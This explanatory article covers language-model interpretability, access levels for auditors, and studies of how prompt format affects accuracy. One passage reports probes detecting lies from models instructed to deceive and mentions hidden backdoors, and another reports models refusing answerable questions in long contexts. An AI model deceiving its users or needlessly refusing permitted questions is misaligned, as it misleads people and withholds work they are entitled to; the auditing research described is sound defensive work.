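# How structured input and interpretability tools help professionals understand language models

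## What makes a language model a black box

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. Its developers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the estimates fit a very large body of existing writing. Lawyers, accountants, doctors and buyers now use such models in their work, and most of them see only the text that goes in and the text that comes out. Engineers call a system a black box when an observer sees only its inputs and outputs.

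People who want to know more can use structured input or interpretability tools. With structured input, they arrange the input into consistently marked parts, as in a table or a form, then change one part and see how the answer changes. Interpretability tools are software that displays or alters the model's intermediate calculations. Both approaches require some understanding of what happens between the question and the answer.

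### From input to answer

Software first splits the input into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and every model has its own way of splitting. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens* that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits the word "Colosseum" into four tokens. All the tokens a model receives for one answer form its context, which includes any instructions the provider has added that the user can't see.

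The model turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a series of processing steps called layers, each of which revises it. The list for one token at a given layer is called an activation. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information only from earlier tokens, so the activations for a document's opening words are the same whatever comes after them.

After the last layer the model compares the activation, *h*, with a stored list of numbers, *w*(*y*), for every token *y* in its vocabulary. The comparison gives each token a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

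score(*y*) = *h* · *w*(*y*)

probability(*y*) = exp(score(*y*)) / sum of exp(score(*v*)) over all tokens *v*

A token whose score is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. The software picks one token from this distribution, either the most probable one or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, then adds it to the text and runs the model again. A 300-token reply therefore takes 300 runs. Because the draw can be random, the same question may produce different replies, and a user who has seen one reply has seen only one of the possibilities.

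Diffusion language models are an exception to this token-by-token procedure. They learn to restore text in which some positions are blank, and can fill several positions at once. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, Steerling-8B, which fills positions in parallel within one block of text, then moves on to the next.

### Numbers without names

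Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, can print every number in it but would learn almost nothing from the printout. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, has 80 layers, and each layer produces an activation, a list of 8,192 numbers, for every token. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces about 65 million numbers.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) distinguishes functions that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from functions that a company keeps secret. A commercial language model is a black box in both senses. Publishing its weights ends the secrecy but doesn't make the model any less complicated.

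Nobody wrote the weights of a language model; training set them by reducing prediction errors. Madsen and colleagues stress that nothing in ordinary training requires representations that divide into units a person could name. A large spreadsheet may also be hard to understand, but its columns have headings and somebody wrote each formula for a reason. Someone examining a language model lacks both a translation from its numbers into terms such as "late delivery" or "doubtful credit" and evidence that such a translation is right.

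When a user asks a language model to explain its answer, the model generates more text. Training does not ensure that this text describes the computation that produced the answer. The explanation may be accurate, but the user would need another way to check.

### What a user can reach

Someone using a chat window sees only the text of the model's replies. Cen and Alur (2024) classify this as black-box access in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) report in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors of the leading commercial models had little more access at the time.

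Some providers also return output probabilities to programmers. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that gives the program the logarithm of each reply token's probability and, on request, up to five of the most likely tokens at that position, with their log probabilities. A value of 0 means certainty, and −0.69 means a probability of one half. These probabilities show which other tokens came close to being chosen at each step, but not why. When Google brought the feature to its Gemini models, Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that "the model's reasoning is no longer a black box", which goes much too far.

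The feature has also become harder to get. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no probabilities, while the older 2.5 Flash did. Users in an OpenAI forum thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, describe the same gap for reasoning models, which generate intermediate working before they answer. These are user reports, but OpenAI's reference page for programmers, *Create chat completion*, does warn that support for individual settings differs by model, particularly among newer reasoning models.

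Someone with full access to a language model can read and change its weights and activations. Anyone with a large enough computer can have this access to an open-weight model. But the most powerful models run on their owners' machines, and outsiders can only send them queries, as *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes. Even when a model's internals are open, they are hard to use. For closed models, Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", which lets outsiders run any analysis they like on the system but not copy its weights.

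Writers on auditing use "white-box" for full access and "grey-box" for access between white-box and black-box, but they define grey-box differently. For Casper and colleagues, it is any limited view of the model's inner workings, such as token probabilities or some activations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds the ability to train the model further on one's own data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to logs, hidden instructions, document stores and records of tool use, without any view of the model's internals. A company that deploys another firm's model typically has this last kind of access, which is useful because it shows the whole context the model received, something a chat user never sees. Because the definitions vary, it is safer to list what a person can access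 than to call the access grey-box.

### Three questions and the access they need

Suppose a buyer gives a model a supplier's record, asks whether to renew the contract, and gets the answer "no". The buyer might want to know what the model would answer for other suppliers, which entry in the record led to this answer, or what inside the model produced it.

| Question | Output text only | With output probabilities | With weights and activations |
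|---|---|---|---|
| What will it do? | Enough for ordinary cases, with many queries | Reveals close calls | Helps to find rare failures |
| Which part of the input mattered? | Change the part and see whether the answer changes | Measures shifts too small to change the answer | Estimates sensitivity to every token at once |
| What inside the model produced the answer? | Cannot settle it | Cannot settle it | Necessary |

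Output text is very useful for predicting a language model's behaviour. Cen and Alur point out that query results are unmistakably evidence about the system under test, which is less true of its code or training data. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) describes a language model that carried out complete audits of small clinical prediction networks using a calculator and queries, without having the model file. It also reports that a few lines of code did as well once a person knew what kind of problem to look for. Querying is weakest at finding rare behaviours. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so testers choose the ones they think are relevant. Casper and colleagues cite failures that this misses, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off.

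In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the benefit of further access. They trained small neural networks, known as probes, to carry out audits, and varied what each probe could see, how many queries it had and how large it was. One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. For all but the smaller probes, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is a property of the classifier's outputs.

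Detecting lies was different. For this task, each of four open-weight language models had its own probes, which examined replies the model had given under instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. Their score was the chance that a probe rates a random lie as more suspect than a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5. With 3,000 examples and no activations, the probes averaged 0.90. With the activations of a single layer, they reached 0.92 with 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000. Other methods might get more out of the text, so these figures are lower bounds on what each level of access allows. They still show that the text of a reply is not always enough to tell whether it is honest, even when the question can be answered.

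Finding out which part of the input mattered calls for comparison. The user removes or alters one part, runs the model again and looks at what has changed. Madsen and colleagues define the influence of token *i* on an output token *y* as a difference:

influence(*i*) = score(*y*) with the full input − score(*y*) with token *i* absent

A user who sees only a model's text can tell whether removing part of the input changes the answer from "no" to "yes". Output probabilities would also show smaller effects, such as "no" falling from 0.9 to 0.6. But something has to stand in for the removed token, and if the model met no such gaps in training, the measured difference may reflect its response to a strange input and have little to do with the part removed. Users with access to the weights can also compute gradients, which estimate how the score responds to a tiny change in the numbers that represent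 each token. Deleting a clause from a contract is a much larger change, so gradients and deletion can give different results.

A language model's output is never enough to determine how the model produced it, because different computations can give the same answers. Telling those computations apart requires inspecting the model's activations, and preferably changing them.

### Two tests of understanding

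Suppose the buyer comes to believe that the model rejects suppliers with late deliveries. The buyer can test this by writing down predictions of the model's answers for a set of new records and then running it on them. The records must differ in kind, not just in detail, from those the buyer has already seen, because a pattern that holds for one kind may not hold for another. For example, Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors, with full access and the most data, scored 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on but 0.67 on other types. A plausible reason is that they had partly learned to recognise traces of an instruction to deceive, which other lies may not contain.

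Another test is to change the supposed cause, keep everything else as it was, and see whether the expected effect follows. The buyer would raise the number of late deliveries and leave the rest of the record alone. Madsen and colleagues put the requirement in a formula. An explanation implies a certain change in the output score, Δ̂, which the user works out before making the intervention. The intervention then produces an actual change, Δ. The explanation agrees with the model if

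|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where ξ is a tolerance fixed in advance. They add the condition that the intervention should resemble what the model met in training, for the reason that makes "absent" troublesome.

The same test works inside a model. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter copies one activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was sufficient, in that context, to change the answer. Researchers call this activation patching. They repeat it across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts because one success is little evidence about other sentences.

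An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still be wrong about what would happen if an input were changed. Rudin gives the standard example. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but don't explicitly use race. Race is correlated with both in the data, so an explanation that refers to race could match the model's predictions quite well while being false about how the model arrives at them. Changing only the person's race in the file, with age and criminal history left the same, would not change the prediction. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica may have made this mistake when it concluded that COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts, depends on race.

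A faithful explanation identifies what produced the model's output. An explanation that predicts the output correctly is not necessarily faithful, but prediction is enough for some tasks. A buyer who only wants to know which files to check by hand can use an explanation that predicts errors, even if it is wrong about their cause. A buyer who has to justify a rejection to the supplier needs an explanation that is right about what produced it.

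### Explaining afterwards or building for interpretation

In the 2019 journal version of her paper, Rudin argues from cases like this that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and use models that are interpretable in themselves. She objects to the common practice of building a second, simpler model to imitate the first. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes. A simple model that matched the original everywhere would make the original unnecessary. One that matches it 90 per cent of the time misleads in the other 10, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has no good reason to trust it in any case.

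Rudin calls the usual defence of black boxes, that they are more accurate than interpretable models, a myth, at least for data that come as meaningful columns. For example, a judge can read a list of three rules about age and past crimes that predicts re-arrest as well as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors.

The main reply is that explanations can be imperfect and still have value. Sullivan (2024) observes in *SIDEs* that scientists have not historically required strict truth, and that their models contain many deliberate distortions. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, but it still helps people understand gases. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly argues for refining and validating explanations instead of giving them up.

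The reply seems right that an explanation can be informative even if it must be wrong. But engineers can rely on the gas law because they know roughly at which pressures and temperatures it fails, and explanations of language models seldom come with such limits. Until somebody has tested where an explanation fails, Rudin's 10 per cent remains a problem, especially for the people whose cases fall within it.

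Her own remedy is hard to apply to language, because a list of three rules cannot summarise a contract. Her advice still holds when the task is only to score suppliers on six columns of figures, where a simple scoring formula is a better choice than a language model. For tasks that need free text, the alternative is a language model with interpretable parts. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) survey such designs in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They count a method as intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the path of computation, so that altering them alters the output. These designs usually lose some flexibility or require extra work to label data.

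Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs, is a large attempt at this. It has a module of concepts with human-readable descriptions just before the final scores, and each token's score is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions plus a remainder that belongs to no concept. Madsen and colleagues report that the model comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. They do not claim that people can understand the whole model. A concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, for example, and the layers that feed the concept module are still those of an ordinary network. Someone whose employer has chosen a closed commercial model does not have this option and can only test the model and explain its behaviour afterwards.

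### One supplier record in four formats

The part of the process that every user controls is the input. Here is an invented record, first as prose:

```
Supplier Halden Fasteners has payment terms of 45 days. It made
3 late deliveries in 2025, and its contract ends on 31 March 2027.
```

As labelled lines:

```
Supplier: Halden Fasteners
Payment terms: 45 days
Late deliveries in 2025: 3
Contract ends: 31 March 2027
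```

As a table in Markdown, a convention for marking up plain text:

```
| Supplier | Payment terms | Late deliveries in 2025 | Contract ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden Fasteners | 45 days | 3 | 31 March 2027 |
```

And in JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data:

```
{
  "supplier": "Halden Fasteners",
  "payment_terms": "45 days",
  "late_deliveries_2025": 3,
  "contract_ends": "31 March 2027"
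}
```

The labelled lines, the table and the JSON are structured input, unlike the prose. A person would take the same four facts from each version, but the model receives four different sequences of tokens. The table contains vertical bars, the JSON contains braces and quotation marks, and the word order varies.

In the prose, the number 3 comes before "late deliveries". Attention reaches only backwards, so the activations for "3" cannot draw on those words, but later tokens, such as those of the buyer's question at the end, can draw on both. In the labelled lines and the JSON, the label comes directly before the number. In the table, all the headings come first, then a row of dashes, and only the position of the 3 in its row connects it with the right heading. Finding out whether any of this changes the answer requires experiments that vary the format and hold the facts constant.

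Structure also makes the input easier to test. The buyer can delete the one line about late deliveries from the labelled version and run the model again to see whether its answer changes. To remove the same fact from the prose version, the buyer has to rewrite a sentence, which changes the wording as well as the fact.

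## Experiments that change the format and keep the facts

If presenting the same facts in a different format changes a language model's scores on the same questions, and nothing else has changed, the cause must be the format or chance. Often, though, something else has also changed, such as the length of the text or the kind of answer requested.

### Small changes and large swings

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the punctuation after a label, the spacing between fields, capitalization and the numbering of options, all details most people would overlook. On 53 classification tasks, they gave each model one or five solved examples followed by a new case. For each task they drew ten formats at random and measured the spread, the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst.

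The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, but several tasks had spreads of more than 70. In a task that sorted short passages by the kind of stereotype they contained, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4 to 83 per cent. In tests with 320 formats, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

They found no rule for choosing a good format. When they changed a format in two small steps, accuracy rose twice or fell twice in about a third of cases, as it would if the three accuracy scores were in random order, so the effect of the first change did not predict the effect of the second. Formats also transferred poorly between models. If either Meta's LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14 per cent chance that the other led by at least two points in a different format.

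*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) compares formats closer to an office user's choices: plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML, a notation that marks fields with labels and indentation. Two versions each of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received the same instructions and examples in each format. On a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, one GPT-3.5 version scored 59.7 per cent with JSON and 50.0 with Markdown, while a GPT-4 version scored higher with Markdown (81.2) than with JSON (73.9). On programming problems, the older GPT-4 version solved 76 per cent with a plain-text prompt and 22 per cent with a JSON one, while the newer version's score varied by less than four points.

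He et al. chose the best and worst formats after seeing the scores and then tested the difference between them for significance, which makes chance differences look more significant than they are. A gap of 54 points would pass a stricter test, but some of the smaller gaps might not.

Part of these swings comes from the marking. By He and colleagues' count, a GPT-3.5 model gave identical responses to the exam questions in Markdown and in JSON only 16 per cent of the time. Two unrelated sets of answers, one 60 per cent right and the other 50 per cent right, would both be right on about 30 per cent of the questions, so the count probably treated differently worded answers as different.

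Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, measured how much the scoring method affects results. They put questions to seven models through 12 templates, which varied the wording of the instructions and the labelling of the options. One common automatic method scores whichever permitted answer the model assigns the highest probability. Google's Gemma-2 scored between 25 and 90 per cent on one set of questions under this method, depending on the template. When a second language model instead judged whether each written reply meant the same as the correct answer, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point.

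Sclar and colleagues used the probability method for most of their results, so their spreads probably include some of this artefact, but it doesn't account for all of the effect of format. When people marked a sample of the replies in Hua and colleagues' study, they found that 27 per cent of the questions were answered correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), a later study along the same lines as Sclar and colleagues', still found accuracy shifts of 30 points from changing only the separator between solved examples. A buyer who reads every reply avoids the marking problem, but one who uses a program to check whether the first word is "no" does not.

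### An invented universe in four formats

Unlike these studies, *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) varied the amount of material as well as the format. Its facts come from the "Book of Veyra", an invented universe of 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures that a program assembled from lists of syllables and ranges of numbers. These names cannot have appeared in any model's training data, and guessing a star's name would almost never work, so a correct answer has to come from the supplied text.

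The Markdown version gives each entity a heading and lists its attributes as bullet points with bold labels. Eliav's plain text version has the same lines without the markup. The prose version turns the attributes into sentences, and the table version gives each entity a separate two-column table. The plain text version keeps its labels, like the second version of the Halden record, so the experiment compares three kinds of structured input with prose, although Eliav describes the plain text as unstructured. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and two open-weight Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion weights.

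In the first of two experiments, each model had to write a short essay that obeyed between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule. Each combination of model, format, number of rules and position in the prompt had 20 trials.

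Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94 per cent of its essays when given 10 rules, in 24 per cent when given 40, and in none when given 80. Across all five models, about four of the 800 essays written under 80 rules followed every rule, and none did under 120 or 160.

Perfect compliance is a harsh measure, though. If a model followed each rule 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would follow all 80 in only 1.7 per cent of its essays (0.95⁸⁰). When every format scores near zero, the scores also can't differ much between formats. The share of individual rules followed is more informative. By that measure, Markdown and plain text were mostly within 2.5 points of each other. Gemini Flash did 5.1 points better with Markdown at 80 rules but slightly worse at 120. Qwen 35B did better with plain text at every number of rules above 10, by up to 4.8 points.

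One model, Gemini Flash, did much worse when the rules were in prose or a table. Its compliance rate was 18 points lower in prose than in plain text with 40 rules, and 15 points lower in a table than in plain text with 80. Eliav read the affected replies and found that many contained no essay, only what looked like the end of the model's private reasoning as it checked the rules. Such a reply fails most of the checks even if the model processed the rules correctly.

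The position of the rules often mattered more than their format. Eliav put them either in the system prompt, which holds the instructions an application sends before the conversation, or in the user's message. At 160 rules, moving them to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B, lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference for Sonnet 5. Someone who tries out a format in a chat window and then builds it into an application's system prompt has changed the position of the rules as well as their format.

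### Recall in long contexts

In the second experiment, Eliav put the invented facts into the context and varied the number of entities from 34 (about 2,000 tokens) to 8,779 (about 512,000 tokens). At each length, Eliav asked 20 questions about stated facts, 20 that contained a mistake and 20 about facts missing from the text, and repeated each question three times. Eliav tested Haiku and the Qwen models only up to 128,000 tokens because longer contexts would not fit.

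Up to 64,000 tokens, every model answered 98 to 100 per cent of the questions about stated facts correctly in every format. That is nearly 1,100 records, more than most buyers would ever paste into a chat. Clear differences appeared only in longer contexts:

| Model and nominal context | Plain text | Markdown | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku, 128,000 tokens | 0.383 | 0.817 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
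| Sonnet 5, 256,000 tokens | 0.850 | 0.950 | 0.967 | 0.933 |
| Sonnet 5, 512,000 tokens | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.817 |
| Gemini Flash, 256,000 tokens | 0.950 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.950 |
| Gemini Flash, 512,000 tokens | 0.933 | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.950 |

Haiku's 38 per cent on plain text, against 82 to 87 per cent on the other formats, is the largest gap in the study. Sonnet 5, on the other hand, did best on plain text at 512,000 tokens. Before the experiment Eliav had registered two possible outcomes, that every labelled format would beat prose or that tables would beat the rest. Neither happened, and prose came first or joint first in two of the five rows. (Eliav's discussion calls the table format worst or joint worst in two rows where the figures put it second and joint first.)

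The lengths in the table are nominal, because the same facts take a different number of tokens in each format. The largest context was 374,446 tokens as plain text, 471,016 as Markdown and 511,985 as tables. The shorter length might have helped Sonnet 5 do better on plain text, but length can't fully explain the results, because scores on the tables were well above those on the shorter Markdown version, and Haiku did worst on plain text.

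Much of the apparent difference in Sonnet 5's recall between Markdown and plain text came from how often it answered at all. In about 15 of its 60 replies on Markdown at 512,000 tokens, the model said that the information was insufficient, and these refusals made up three quarters of its wrong answers. It got about 40 of the other 45 or so questions right, or 89 per cent, which is close to its score on plain text.

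Refusals rose even more sharply when the question contained a mistake, such as the wrong width for a star. Haiku refused none of these questions at 2,000 tokens, 70 per cent at 64,000 and 90 per cent at 128,000. Sonnet 5 refused 79 per cent at 512,000. A general failure to find facts probably doesn't explain the refusals, since Haiku still answered nearly every straightforward question correctly at 64,000 tokens. The models seldom accepted the mistake, and the highest rate in any condition was 8.3 per cent.

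No model invented an answer in 5,760 replies to questions about facts missing from the text. Refusing counts as correct for these questions, so in long contexts the result may partly reflect a tendency to refuse everything. The result is better evidence at 2,000 tokens, where four of the five models refused less than 4 per cent of the questions that contained a mistake. If a model replies "insufficient information" to a question about a very long file, it is worth asking again with only the relevant records.

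Comparing lengths is harder than comparing formats because Eliav drew new questions for each length. As a check, Eliav asked 20 questions from the shortest context again at every longer one. But the facts needed to answer them are always in roughly the first 2,000 tokens, so this check provides little evidence about facts deep in a long document.

### When a gap could be chance

Sonnet 5's scores of 0.867 on plain text and 0.667 on Markdown each come from 60 replies, and a different 60 would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error estimates the typical size of such chance variation. For a score *p* from *n* independent replies,

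standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For the gap between two scores, the squares of their standard errors add up:

√(0.867 × 0.133 / 60 + 0.667 × 0.333 / 60) = √(0.0019 + 0.0037) ≈ 0.075

The gap of 0.200 is therefore about 2.7 standard errors. If the two formats were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 comparisons.

But the 60 replies came from only 20 questions. If the model gives the same answer each time, the two extra repeats of each question add no information and *n* is 20. The standard error of the gap is then 0.130, and the gap of 20 points, or four questions, is about 1.5 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in eight comparisons. The right standard error lies between this one and the one for *n* = 60, depending on how often the repeats agree.

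Haiku's 48-point gap is more reliable. It is more than six standard errors if all 60 replies count, and still more than 3.5 if only 20 do.

Another reason for caution is that Eliav tabulated the rows where the formats differed. Four formats make six pairs, so five rows contain 30 pairs. If the formats were equally good, we should still expect one or two of the 30 pairs to pass the usual one-in-20 test by chance.

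Repeating questions can make a result look much more certain than it is. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, had models sort 48 short workplace messages into four categories with invented names, and ran each test five times. When the system prompt defined the categories in prose, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off got 91 per cent right. With the same definitions as a block of JSON it got 79 per cent, a difference of about six messages, while the Claude models changed by about three points at most. The standard error of the 91 per cent across the five runs was 0.4 points, which indicates how closely another run on the same messages would match. The standard error from having only 48 messages was 4.1 points, which indicates how far the result might differ on a new set of messages.

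*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) shows that an apparent effect can nearly disappear when a model is tested on more questions. Ku varied the instructions rather than the format of the data, and used questions from the American law school admission test. On 77 questions, one small model scored 53, 60 and 70 per cent under three styles of instruction, a difference that would pass most significance tests. On 1,037 other questions, it scored 63, 62 and 63 per cent. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, Ku established that the styles differed by less than two points, which is a stronger claim than not having found a difference.

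Anyone comparing formats should add new questions before repeating old ones. When accuracy is around 90 per cent, a gap of two standard errors between formats is about 19 percentage points with 20 questions per format, but only five with 290. Asking the same questions in both formats makes the comparison more precise, because the tester can focus on the questions whose answers changed. Anyone who tries several formats and keeps the best one should test it again on questions that weren't used to choose it.

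### What formats cost

Providers usually charge by the token, so markup costs money. With one standard tokeniser, Eliav's prose took 22 per cent more tokens than the plain text, the Markdown 26 per cent more and the tables 37 per cent more.

Eliav divides accuracy by relative cost to find the best value. At 128,000 tokens, Haiku is equally accurate with prose and tables, but prose scores higher on this measure, 0.71 to 0.63, because it costs less. That ranking is sensible when the accuracies are equal, but the ratio can mislead when they differ. For example, it ranks a format that is right 70 per cent of the time above one that is right 90 per cent of the time and costs 30 per cent more. A buyer would do better to compare the cost of the extra tokens with the cost of a wrong decision about a supplier.

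The number of tokens a table takes depends on its layout. Eliav's tables took many because each entity had its own table, so the column headings recurred thousands of times. *Better Think with Tables* (2024) put the records in one wide table that gave each heading once, and this usually took fewer tokens than prose or JSON.

File size can also be a poor guide to token use when a model works as an agent, searching files for itself. In *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, McMillan (2026) had 11 models write database queries after looking up the database's layout in YAML, Markdown, JSON or TOON, a compact notation meant to save tokens. The TOON files were about 25 per cent smaller than the YAML files, but the agents used 38 per cent more tokens with TOON. Each search returned denser text, and some models tried search patterns suited to more familiar formats before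 they found one that worked. In the worst case, a model needed 16 searches instead of three. With Markdown, the agents used 60 per cent more tokens than with YAML.

### Experiments with other results

*Better Think with Tables*, unlike Eliav, also found that models were more accurate with tables than with prose. Eight models received records of footballers, films or people's personal details, and requests that combined two conditions, such as finding the left-footed players from Argentina. Every model found matching records more accurately with tables, and the average score rose from 55.5 to 62.1. The paper's headline figure is an average relative gain of 40 per cent, but the average absolute gain was 5.3 points. Much of that came from requests to change matching records, where the average rose from 8.5 to 20.5. Half of that rise was due to Gemini 1.5 Flash, which went from 21.9 to 70.4.

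The study also tested prose that repeats one sentence pattern for every player. For finding records in the football data, ordinary prose averaged 68.3, the repeated pattern 70.6 and the table 74.0. Regular wording alone therefore accounted for about two fifths of the table's advantage over ordinary prose.

The result may differ from Eliav's because the task was different. Eliav asked for one attribute of one named entity, which any labelled record supplies. Finding all the left-footed Argentinians means comparing the same two attributes across many records, and a shared table puts each attribute in the same place in every row. A buyer would therefore have more reason to try a table for "Which suppliers were late more than twice?" than for "When does Halden's contract end?"

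In *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation*, Chen, Huang and Sun (2026) asked models to calculate the power flowing through a small electrical network. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was 0.257 when a paragraph described the network and 0.789 when JSON did, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's error fell from 0.772 to 0.590. But the JSON prompt also spelled out the procedure and told the model to write out every step. A third prompt did the same with the data in bullet points, and Gemini's error was 0.616, so most of the increase appeared with the extra instructions and output, even without JSON. In a second set of 100 cases with similar prompts, the simple paragraph lost its advantage, and Gemini did best when it had to write out the steps.

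Other studies found no overall effect of format on accuracy. In *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025), ten models checked whether medical reviews followed a reporting checklist. Their average accuracy was between 78.7 and 79.7 per cent when the checklist was supplied in Markdown, JSON, XML (another notation with labelled parts) or plain text, but only 45.2 per cent without it. On programming tasks, *PromptResponse* (2026) found no significant difference between formats in how many programs passed their tests, although prompts in JSON and YAML led to replies that were more similar to one another.

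An average over several models can hide effects that cancel out. The four formats McMillan tested had average scores between 72.3 and 75.4 per cent, a range that chance could easily produce. GPT-5 mini's scores varied by no more than 1.6 points across the formats, but Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 71 per cent with Markdown and 51 with JSON. A company that uses only one model should look at that model's scores rather than the average.

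*Format as a Prior* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on pairs of contradictory sources, such as a passage of text and a table. The models tended to favour ordinary text, or facts written as subject–relation–object triples, over tables and Wikipedia's summary boxes. They mentioned both claims in only 3 to 24 per cent of replies, but did so much more often when both sources were plain text. If an email and a spreadsheet disagree about Halden's payment terms, the model may favour the email because of its format and never mention the conflict. Converting both to the same format before asking is an easy precaution.

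### How far a result carries

A well-run comparison can establish that a format changed a particular model's score on a particular task. Haiku's collapse on plain text at 128,000 tokens is good evidence of such an effect, but it doesn't justify a general rule against plain text, which was Sonnet 5's best format at 512,000 tokens. Stronger models may be less sensitive to format overall. In McMillan's tests, scores varied between formats by 2 to 5 points for the three most capable models and by 10 to 20 for the openly available ones. But GPT-5.4's 12-point drop with JSON shows that a capable model can still be sensitive, and the reversal between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 means that a company has to repeat its test when the provider replaces the model.

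We also can't tell from the scores why a format matters. Haiku may have failed to find the facts without headings to separate the records, or it may have found them and refused to answer. Reading the wrong replies would help distinguish these explanations. It would also help to restore one kind of markup at a time, first the headings and then the bold labels, until the score recovered. That would identify which markup affects Haiku's answers, but not what it changes inside the model. Finding that out requires altering the model's activations, which outside researchers can't do because Anthropic does not publish Haiku's weights.

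## Tests on tables, records and structured answers

The invented records in Eliav's experiments were tidy, but tables at work often have headings that span several columns, notes that change what a number means, or more rows than a model can take in. Several research groups have used such tables to build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers.

### Benchmarks built from working documents

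*TeleTables* (Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,220 tables from 13 technical standards for mobile networks. Language models drafted 3,000 multiple-choice questions about the tables, and eight telecoms experts helped to cut these to 500. Twenty open-weight models answered each question 16 times, and each model's most frequent answer counted as its final one. Without the table, no general-purpose model got more than 40.6 per cent of the questions right, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. With the table, the best model got 92.6 per cent right.

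Seven models received the tables in different formats. HTML, the markup language of web pages, was the best single format for five of them, but it beat the next best by only 0.2 to 2 points, or one to ten questions out of 500. Meta's two Llama models did best with Markdown, by similarly small margins. Markdown also used 42 per cent fewer tokens than HTML. Pictures of the tables did much worse. Google's Gemma scored 81 per cent with HTML and 54 per cent with images, which used about nine times as many tokens, so copying a table as text is better than pasting a screenshot.

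The type of question affected accuracy far more than the choice between HTML and Markdown. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered 94.7 per cent of simple lookups correctly but only 62.5 per cent of questions that combined several conditions. In one case, a table assigned index numbers 424 to 703 to "4 layers" and marked 704 to 1024 as reserved. An older model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, repeated both ranges correctly but then chose 1022 over 513 as an index for four layers. A different format would probably not have fixed this error, because the model had found the right cells but got the comparison wrong.

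*T2R-bench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on writing whole reports from tables, using 457 tables from industry and 910 questions. Each report received three scores. Other models checked numerical accuracy by writing code to recalculate the report's figures from the table. A program measured coverage by comparing the report with a list of key points that people had checked. A language model judged general quality, including coherence and depth.

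The best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 62.7. It scored 89.5 for general quality but only 53.5 for numerical accuracy and 45.1 for coverage. Reports by human experts on a sample of 50 questions averaged 89.3. A manager who judged DeepSeek-R1's reports by how well they read would have trusted many wrong figures. Three models also received the tables in other formats, and all three scored highest with Markdown, by 1 to 5 points.

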